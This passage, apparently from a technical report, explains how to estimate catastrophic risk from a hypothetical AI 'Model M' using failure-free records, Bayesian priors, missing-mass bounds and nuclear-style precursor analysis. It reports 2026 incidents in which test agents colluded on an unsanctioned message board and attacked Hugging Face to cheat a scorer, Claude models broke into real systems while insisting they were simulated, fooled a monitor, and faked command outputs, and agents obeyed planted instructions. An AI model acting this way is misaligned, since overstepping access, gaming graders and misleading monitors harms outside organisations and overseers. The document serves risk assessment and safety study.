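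Replay also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show what happens when many agents influence one another. OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with messages telling it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The messages were fixed in advance, though. OpenAI has also seen agents working for the same user communicate with one another in internal testing, and says its measurements don't cover this.

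People and institutions will also change their behaviour once the model is in use. The event tree for the power grid used a 10% chance that operators fail to restore power in time after a harmful command gets through. After a year in which Model M made few mistakes, they might watch it less closely. If their failure rate rose to 30%, the yearly risk from that pathway would go from 8 to 24 in 100,000, more than twice the tolerance, even if all of Model M's replies matched the replay.

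## What testing and use without a catastrophe can prove

If Model M gets through all these tests and its first months of real use without a catastrophe, the developer has a failure-free record, meaning a period of testing or operation in which the event of interest never occurred. A long record is strong evidence about everyday faults but much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a model with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe would most likely have produced the same record.

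### The rule of three

If each demand independently fails with probability p, the chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the analyst sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n demands without a failure, an analyst can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, a failure-free record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on the prior.

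A million clean sessions with Model M put an upper bound of 3 in a million on its rate of catastrophe per session. That is about 100 million times the developer's tolerance of 2.7 in 100 trillion. Even after a year of real use, with 3.65 billion clean sessions, the analyst can't exclude a rate of three catastrophes a year, which would mean a 95% chance of at least one in the next year. Proving directly that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years of clean operation.

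### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before frontier models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

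They also examined whether developers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, the extrapolation implied that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it helps less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

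Regulators can have good reason to want a level of safety that nobody can demonstrate by testing. Civil aircraft have a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a system just meeting this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating such safety this way.

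*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

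In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one poster asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would probably carry ordinary customers, who would face the risk while the developer was still measuring it. The evidence from Model M's billions of sessions has the same drawback.

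Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, software that receives few inputs in use, because testers can run through years of its inputs quickly. If the software takes one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Model M's work with critical systems is partly like this, because it makes up only 365,000 sessions a year. If the developer allocated its whole tolerance to accidents in those sessions, it would need about 11 billion clean simulated sessions instead of 110 trillion. At a dollar each, they would cost $11 billion, and they would prove nothing unless the simulated hospitals and power grids behaved like real ones and the grader recognised every disaster.

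### The same record with different priors

Bayes' rule lets an assessor combine the record with other evidence, but the result then depends heavily on that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about a system's failure rate. After the system has run for any length of time without failing, this assessor should see a 50% chance that it will run for as long again without failing. After a year without a catastrophe from Model M, the same assessor would therefore see a 50% chance of one in the next year.

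Other assessors might start with beliefs equivalent to having observed some number of years without a catastrophe. The table uses the same type of prior for all of them.

| Prior belief is worth | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Chance in the second year, after a clean first year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No usable figure | 50% |
| 9 clean years | 10% | 9.1% |
| 99 clean years | 1% | 0.99% |
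| 9,999 clean years | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Only the last assessor's estimate meets the tolerance after the clean year, and it did so before the year began. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about software that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. Someone willing to test it for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe before testing that it meets that requirement.

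The shape of the prior matters as well as its average. Suppose another assessor also puts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at 1%, but only because the model might have the hidden flaw from the earlier example, which causes a catastrophe once in a million sessions. A model with that flaw would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a day of 10 million sessions without a catastrophe. After one clean day, this assessor's estimate falls to about 1 in 2 million, while the estimate of the assessor with 99 imaginary clean years stays at 1%. Neither assessor could easily defend the exact shape of their prior.

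### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors specify only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, instead of a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an assessor who has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε and wants to show that it is at most p, where p is greater than ε.

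Infinitely many priors fit that description. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst of them puts all the belief on just two failure rates. For a clean record, the good possibility sits at ε, which makes a good system as failure-prone as the assessor's belief allows. The bad possibility sits just above p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing the test. After n clean demands, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

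θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the developer is 90% confident that Model M sends confidential data to the wrong person in at most one task in a million. It wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and runs 10,000 test tasks without seeing this failure. A model at one in a million would pass such a test 99% of the time, and a model just above 1 in 10,000 would pass 37% of the time. The calculation is

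0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96

so the developer can be at least 96% confident. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 73% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 96% | 7,500 |
| 99% | 99.6% | None |

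The rule of three also gives 30,000 tasks, so a strong prior cuts the testing to a quarter and a weak one increases it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-driving cars. To show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who was already 90% confident that they were 100 times safer would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

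But no amount of clean testing supports a bound tighter than the one the assessor started with. The developer could run a trillion clean tasks and still not claim a rate below one in a million on this basis, because it hasn't stated which rates below that figure it considers more likely. To reach Model M's tolerance for catastrophes, it would have to start with a belief about even lower rates. Even with 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 trillion sessions, the developer would need about 12,000 years of clean operation to be 95% confident of meeting the tolerance.

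### Where the 90% comes from

A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the use of priors, arguing that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so its miles on the road are never the only evidence. The assessor still has to turn those precautions into a number. Zhao and colleagues suggest running simulations and formally checking simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car.

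For Model M, this would mean basing the 90% largely on the permission check and similar software outside the neural network. That could work for unauthorised commands to a power grid, because engineers can list the allowed commands. It would work badly for weapons advice or fraud, because no short list of rules separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

A developer's record with earlier models gives only modest support for confidence in the next one. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, eight successes in eight comparable projects would justify 90% confidence that the ninth will succeed. But showing directly that all eight models had failure rates below one in a million would take about 3 million tasks without a failure for each model.

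Careful development does not guarantee reliability either. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) mentions two systems that had high failure rates despite expensive verification. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start on any flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

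The assessor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the developer became 90% confident partly because of the 10,000 clean tasks, it can't use those tasks again to raise the figure to 96%.

### Doubts about independence

All of these calculations treat the demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model an assessor who isn't sure of that. The assessor doesn't know the overall failure rate or the chance that one failure immediately follows another. If that chance equals the overall rate, the demands are independent. If it is 100%, every demand has the same result as the one before, and a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will pass a test of any length 99.99% of the time.

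Salako and Zhao applied this to a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the kind British assessors used for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They assumed a 5% chance that the test results were positively correlated, and took the least favourable prior consistent with that doubt. As failure-free tests accumulated, confidence in the target rose at first, much as it would with independent tests, but then peaked and fell towards zero.

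A simplified version for Model M shows why. The assessor gives three possibilities for some dangerous error:

- an 85% chance that it occurs once in a million tasks
- a 10% chance that it occurs once in 1,000 tasks, in tests as well as in real use
- a 5% chance that it occurs once in 1,000 tasks in real use but never shows up in tests

| Clean test tasks | Confidence that the rate is one in a million |
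|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
| 1 million | 86% |
| 3 million | 46% |
| 5 million | 10% |

Completing the first 10,000 tasks without an error almost rules out an ordinary error rate of 1 in 1,000. As the clean record grows beyond that, it becomes a reason to suspect that the tests are missing errors. A model that errs once in a million tasks would have less than a 1% chance of completing 5 million without an error, whereas a model whose errors never show up in tests would always have a clean record.

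The fall in confidence depends on the assessor's assumptions. If the assessor also allowed some chance that the model never makes the error, that could explain a spotless record. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which confidence held up much better under that assumption.

An unreliable system might pass every test simply because the tests are easier than real use or because the grader misses the failures. A language model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would produce the same results. A developer can check the grader by planting known failures among the test results and counting how many it catches. If it catches most of them, that would be a reason to lower the 5%, whereas more clean tests of the same kind would not be.

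### Widening a release in stages

Developers often release a system to a few users first and admit more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues analyse how far this practice is justified. They ask whether the system will get through the next stage without a mishap, instead of the harder question of whether its failure rate is low enough.

Their assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If that confidence is 90% and the system has run for a period without failure, it has at least a 94% chance of running without failure for a further period five times as long. They use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use that past experience supports.

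The remaining 6% comes from the worst possible flaw, which is rare enough to stay hidden in the trial but common enough to appear in the longer stage that follows. Here, that flaw has a 70% chance of staying hidden during the trial, so a clean trial lowers its probability from 10% to 7.2%. If it exists, it has an 83% chance of causing a mishap in the next stage, so the risk of a mishap from this flaw is 83% of 7.2%, or 6%.

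On these figures, 3 million clean sessions with vetted customers in January would support 15 million sessions in February. The total of 18 million would support 90 million in March, and by April the limit would be above the 300 million sessions planned for Model M each month.

This is a reasonable way to expand a service whose worst failures are expensive but tolerable. But a 6% risk of catastrophe at a single stage is 600 times Model M's tolerance for the whole year. With the same 90% prior, the developer could keep the next stage's risk to 1 in 10,000 only by making that stage about 0.25% as long as all past use. After a year without a catastrophe, the next stage would last less than a day.

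A failure-free record also justifies confidence over a shorter future period when the number of systems in use is growing. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a year of driving without a failure supports confidence in another five years if the number of cars stays constant, but only about a year and a half if a factory keeps adding cars at a steady rate.

The calculation requires the system and its use to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues consider it well suited to small fleets doing a fixed job in a controlled place, such as trucks in a mine, and to the early months of a consumer car. Frequent updates violate this requirement unless the developer can show that they don't make the system less safe. Releasing an AI model to the public after serving only vetted customers also violates it, because the vetted customers' sessions contain little evidence about how the model responds to criminals.

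### Clean sheets and checkpoints

When developers test an agent for a dangerous ability, failure is the reassuring result. Complete success at a long task may be too rare to measure, so testers often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "clean sheet" when the agent fails every time.

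They reanalyse a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, such an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

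If the agent had the same chance of success at every milestone, an 8.8% chance would still produce 40 failures in a row 2.5% of the time, so the record doesn't rule it out. An agent that loses all its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row. From any given starting point, the chance of that is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. There are 166 possible starting points in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the chance of that is above 1% with just 11 attempts.

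Real agents often keep some progress. An agent that has copied a password or saved working code still has it after the next step fails. In longer campaigns, this greatly changes how much testing is needed. To certify a million attempts at a risk of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if each failure erased all progress and about 16 million if it erased none.

Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and that, whatever has happened before, it is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared position. The test does not check either assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite evidence that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. A common cause, such as a prompt that made the agent much better at all four milestones, would also invalidate the calculation.

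### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

So far the tester has known which failure to look for. Missing mass is the probability that the next demand shows a kind of failure that has not appeared before. The standard way to estimate it is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of demands)

This works because, if we remove one test at random, its failure is of a kind not seen in the other tests exactly when that kind occurred only once across all the tests.

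Suppose Model M shows 20 kinds of failure in 5,000 agent tasks, and eight of those kinds appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 8 in 5,000, or 0.16%. Model M will carry out 2 million agent tasks a day, so about 3,200 tasks on its first day would show kinds of failure that the test had missed. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but new kinds of failure could still occur, so the developer also needs an upper bound.

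Developers also tend to check results as they come in and stop testing when the bound seems low enough. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop when the results happen to look misleadingly good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule that stays valid however often the developer checks.

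The rule works like a bet that the missing mass is below a chosen threshold, such as 10%. In a simple version, a gambler's capital grows by 5% after every session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 45% after every session with one. If the missing mass were exactly 10%, the bet would be fair, and if it were higher, the gambler would lose on average. Either way, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital would be at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop testing when the capital reaches that level and be 95% confident that the missing mass is below 10%.

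With these stakes, 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough, and each new kind would add about 12 sessions. Real tests usually take much longer because many new kinds of failure appear early and almost wipe out the capital. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many sizes of stake and many starting times. Stopping late is safe because the missing mass can only fall as testers discover more kinds of failure.

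The rule was tested on records of real programmers working with coding agents, where a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions showed a new kind of failure, and the rule took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than 10% would. When a cheaper, less accurate grader did most of the labelling, the number of fully checked sessions fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943.

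A threshold of 10% is useful for deciding whether to continue an ordinary software test, but lower thresholds need far more sessions. By the rule of three, certifying a missing mass below one in a million would take at least about 3 million sessions, even if no failure of any kind appeared.

### Frequency and severity

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how severe a failure is. Suppose the developer certifies that unseen kinds of failure occur in fewer than one agent task in a million. Model M could still have about 730 such failures in its first year. If all of them are misnamed files, the remaining risk is trivial. If one in 10,000 of them causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 7%, or 700 times the tolerance. The test results and the certificate could be the same in both cases.

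How the developer sorts failures can also hide the difference. If "deletes data without permission" is one kind of failure and Model M deletes a temporary folder in a test, then a later deletion of a hospital's patient records counts as a familiar kind, and the missing mass does not include it. The developer can sort by severity as well as by action, so that the first deletion with serious consequences counts as new, but someone has to decide in advance which consequences are serious.

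Sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures when there is no limit to how much harm one of them could do, because a failure too rare to appear in any feasible test could still account for most of that expected harm. The developer can instead limit the harm that any one failure can do. For example, if the power grid's own equipment prevents Model M from disconnecting more than one substation at a time, that limit applies even to failures nobody has imagined, provided the model can't bypass the equipment.

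## Updating the estimate after incidents and near misses

A year without a catastrophe is seldom a year without incidents. Some incidents complete part of the path to a catastrophe and then stop. Engineers call these near misses, or precursors, and they are common enough for an analyst to count. The analyst can then split the yearly probability of catastrophe into two factors:

yearly probability ≈ near misses per year × chance that a near miss escalates

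The approximation holds as long as the result is small.

### Four near misses in half a year

Suppose Model M's developer counts a near miss whenever the model, working as an agent, enters an outside computer system without permission. A near miss escalates if the intrusion causes Model M's top event.

The assessor needs a prior for each factor. The usual choice for a rate is a gamma distribution, which works like an imaginary record. Gamma(0.5, 1 year) counts as half a near miss in one year. The usual choice for a chance is a beta distribution, and Beta(0.5, 99.5) counts as half an escalation in 100 near misses. To update, the assessor adds the real record to the imaginary one. In this example, the developer finds four near misses in the first half-year, and none escalates.

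| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses per year | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 4.5 / 1.5 = 3 |
| Chance of escalation | 0.5 / 100 = 0.50% | 0.5 / 104 = 0.48% |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | 0.25% | 1.4% |

The estimate rises almost sixfold because intrusions were much more common than the assessor expected. An assessor who looked only at the absence of catastrophes would have lowered it slightly. The lack of escalation in the four near misses is weak evidence that escalation is rare, because even if one near miss in 20 escalated, there would be an 81% chance that none of the four did.

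The result depends heavily on the escalation prior.

| Escalation prior | Average chance of escalation | Yearly estimate before | Yearly estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Beta(0.5, 99.5) | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 9,999.5) | 0.005% | 0.0025% | 0.015% |
| Beta(0.005, 0.995) | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.30% |

The second and fourth priors have the same average, but the fourth has the weight of only one near miss, so four actual near misses change it a lot. For the total estimate to fall, the escalation prior would have to have the weight of less than 0.8 of a near miss, meaning the assessor knew almost nothing about escalation beforehand.

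Near misses that don't escalate are more reassuring when the assessor already expected about that many. If long experience had led the assessor to expect eight a year, four in six months would leave that rate unchanged, and because none escalated, the estimate would fall from 4% to about 3.8%. The reason each near miss stopped also matters. If the outside system's defences stopped Model M and will be there next time, the assessor has reason to lower the chance of escalation. There is less reason to lower it if the intrusion happened to reach a computer with nothing valuable on it, because the next one may reach a computer that does hold something valuable.

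Counting near misses can't show that Model M meets its tolerance of 1 in 10,000. At three near misses a year, the chance of each one escalating would have to be below 1 in 30,000. Showing that with the rule of three would require about 90,000 near misses without an escalation, which would take 30,000 years. The assessor therefore has to estimate the chance of escalation another way. Nuclear regulators use risk models.

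### The nuclear precursor programme

The NRC has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. In their review of the Reactor Safety Study, Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the agency analyse potentially significant precursors as they occurred, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the advice urgent.

As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, a contractor first screens plants' event reports and discards about 85% of them. Analysts then put the most serious of the remaining events into a risk model of the plant. They set whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged.

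Some faults cause no immediate problem. For example, an emergency generator may be unable to start at a time when nobody needs it. For these faults, the analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the fault lasted. If a generator fails its monthly test, they may have to treat it as broken for the whole month since its last successful test. They also check whether a second safeguard was out of service during that time. An event that scores at least one in a million is normally a precursor, and one that scores at least one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

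The highest score in the programme's list of significant precursors is 40%, for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, but operators cooled it with other equipment. Recording the event only as "no core damage" would omit most of the information.

The first precursor report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That was about 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate, and by the NRC's own account, the report was controversial because the figure was so high. An NRC summary gives a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 and lists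 Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California as the three major contributors.

For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the fall partly to more reliable systems and extra protective features. The later figure is close to the worldwide record of three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about 35. But plants changed so much after Three Mile Island that the later record can't show whether the first estimate was wrong for the decade it covered.

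The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would give those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

### Scoring Model M's near misses

Model M's developer can score incidents in the same way with the event tree for the power grid. In that tree, Model M follows 5% of planted instructions, the permission check misses 2% of harmful commands, operators fail to restore power in time after 10% of the missed commands, and 2% of long blackouts cause the top event.

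| What has already happened | Chance that it leads to the top event |
|---|---|
| Model M reads a planted instruction | 1 in 500,000 |
| Model M obeys it | 1 in 25,000 |
| The command gets past the permission check | 1 in 500 |
| A long blackout follows | 1 in 50 |

The developer should use only one row to estimate the yearly total. Multiplying the score in any row by how often that step occurs gives the same 8 in 100,000 a year. Scoring every incident by the furthest step it reached and adding up the scores would give about 31 in 100,000. This would count the same risk several times, because the score for each step already includes the chance of reaching the next one.

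Hidden faults can matter more than visible incidents. Suppose the developer discovers that the permission check let every command through for 30 days. At a rate of two harmful commands a year, the check most likely received none in that time, but the chance of the top event during those 30 days was still about 3 in 10,000, three times the tolerance for the whole year.

### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

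AI agents broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained data from it.

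Many of the agents on the board had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The Fortune article *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents, which happened in seven test runs.

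| Claude model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation |
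| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in the same depth |

In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This later conclusion affects the estimate because a reckless model might still cause harm if it finds another way out of a test after the internet connection is closed.

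Anthropic also reran the internal research model from earlier points in its transcript. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been lucky. Reactor engineers can't repeat an accident this way. If Model M stopped an intrusion by itself, its developer could rerun that moment 1,000 times in simulation. If the model carried on in 700 of the reruns, the assessor should put the chance of reaching the next step near 70%, however well the original incident ended. The estimate would still depend on how convincing the simulation was.

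### Which catastrophe and how much exposure

None of these accounts describes harm anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. The incidents are most relevant to a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, one of the cases in California's definition. They provide almost no evidence about people who use a model to make weapons or commit fraud.

These incidents are also stronger evidence about risk before release than about risk in public use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and the company thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody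 has told the model to attack anything. Model M's developer should therefore apply this evidence first to its separate estimate for internal testing.

For public use, the analyst would also multiply by the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same faulty reasoning can therefore be a common cause of failure in both the model's restraint and the monitor.

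The exposure is much harder to establish. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system, or about one in 23,500. Its second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The first rate is almost 3,000 times the second. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open internet connection and a reason to look beyond its exercise.

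For OpenAI, dividing 700 by tens of thousands of agents would give a rate of a few per cent at most. But the agents recruited and helped one another, so their choices were not independent. It would be better to count the whole attack as one near miss and use the number of large experiments with shared infrastructure as the exposure.

### One cause, several incidents

The earlier example for Model M had four near misses in half a year, roughly the record that Anthropic found for early 2026. But all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from one outside partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. The next table shows how the estimate for Model M would change if its four near misses were linked in a similar way.

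| How the assessor counts | Near misses per year | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One near miss, because of the shared cause | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| Two near misses, as a compromise | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| Four near misses | 3.0 | 1.4% |
| Four near misses, found by a search that catches half | 3.6 | 1.7% |
| Seven near misses, one for each run | 5.0 | 2.3% |

Which row to use depends on the question. The four incidents are close to a single observation of how often test environments leave a connection open. They provide more evidence about how models behave once they have a connection, because four different models were involved. An assessor could use a lower count for the first factor and a higher one for the second.

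### Incidents that nobody counts

An analyst can only count near misses that somebody has found and disclosed. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. The second search found no further cases of similar severity, which is some reassurance, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour by other copies of Claude, a larger search using the same method won't find it.

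Agents can also corrupt the records. METR found that agents had deliberately faked command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it saw were small tests of this way of faking outputs. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Nuclear plants have much less freedom over what they report. Sattison explains that the law requires them to report certain events in a standard format, that NRC inspectors work permanently at every site, and that the penalties for hiding something are severe. He calls compliance "virtually absolute". The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began.

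AI companies have more control over what outsiders see. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents.

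Voluntary disclosure makes comparisons between companies misleading. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results may appear more dangerous than one that has never searched. If a developer reports no near misses, the assessor should ask which records it searched and whether the search would find known incidents planted among them.

Public collections of AI risks don't provide an incident rate. Jackson and colleagues describe MIT's AI Risk Repository as a catalogue of both potential and observed risks, with many overlapping entries, so counting the entries would not give one. Even with the NRC's careful records, Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the reports up to 1997, because the criteria for selecting events and the risk models had changed so much. Similarly, a developer that installs a better monitor will probably record more near misses even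 if its models are becoming safer.

### After a fix

Developers usually fix whatever caused an incident, so the record from before the fix describes a slightly different system. Suppose Model M's developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a fix prevents all further intrusions and a 20% chance that it does nothing. The estimate then falls from 1.4% to about 0.3% a year, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the fix doesn't work.

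If the fix had done nothing, there would be only about a 27% chance of seeing no near misses in the next six months. Seeing none would therefore raise confidence in the fix to about 94% and lower the estimate to about 0.07%. Near misses were common enough for their absence to be informative, whereas six months without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence by itself. This update is valid only if the developer searches for near misses as thoroughly as before.

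A new model can have a different tendency to misbehave, so evidence from the old version should count for somewhat less. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This does not necessarily justify cutting the estimate for a newer model by the same ratio, because its behaviour on the real internet could be quite different. In a related test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

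Results can also depend on the scenario. None of Anthropic's current models, including Mythos 5, attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, but Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in another setting. A developer that tested its fix only against a copy of the last incident could easily become too confident.

### When a clean record raises the estimate

An estimate can also rise without any incident if operating experience shows that the system works in more dangerous conditions than the assessor assumed. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises models that treat every mile of driving as equally risky. His model gives each type of road or weather a separate accident rate, and treats both those rates and the share of miles in each condition as uncertain.

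Suppose an assessor expects a self-driving car to do 10% of its miles in cities and the rest on motorways, but isn't very sure of that mix. The car then drives 100,000 miles without an accident, 30,000 of them in cities. With priors worth one accident in 50,000 city miles, one in a million motorway miles, and 1,000 miles of evidence about the mix, the estimates change as follows:

| | Before | After |
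|---|---|---|
| Share of miles in cities | 10% | 30% |
| Accidents per million city miles | 20 | 12.5 |
| Accidents per million motorway miles | 1 | 0.93 |
| Accidents per million miles overall | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The car now looks safer on both kinds of road, but its overall risk estimate is about 50% higher because it spends more time in cities. A model that treated all miles alike, with a similar starting belief, would have lowered the estimate to about 2.2. Popov finds that conservative Bayesian inference can be too optimistic for the same reason.

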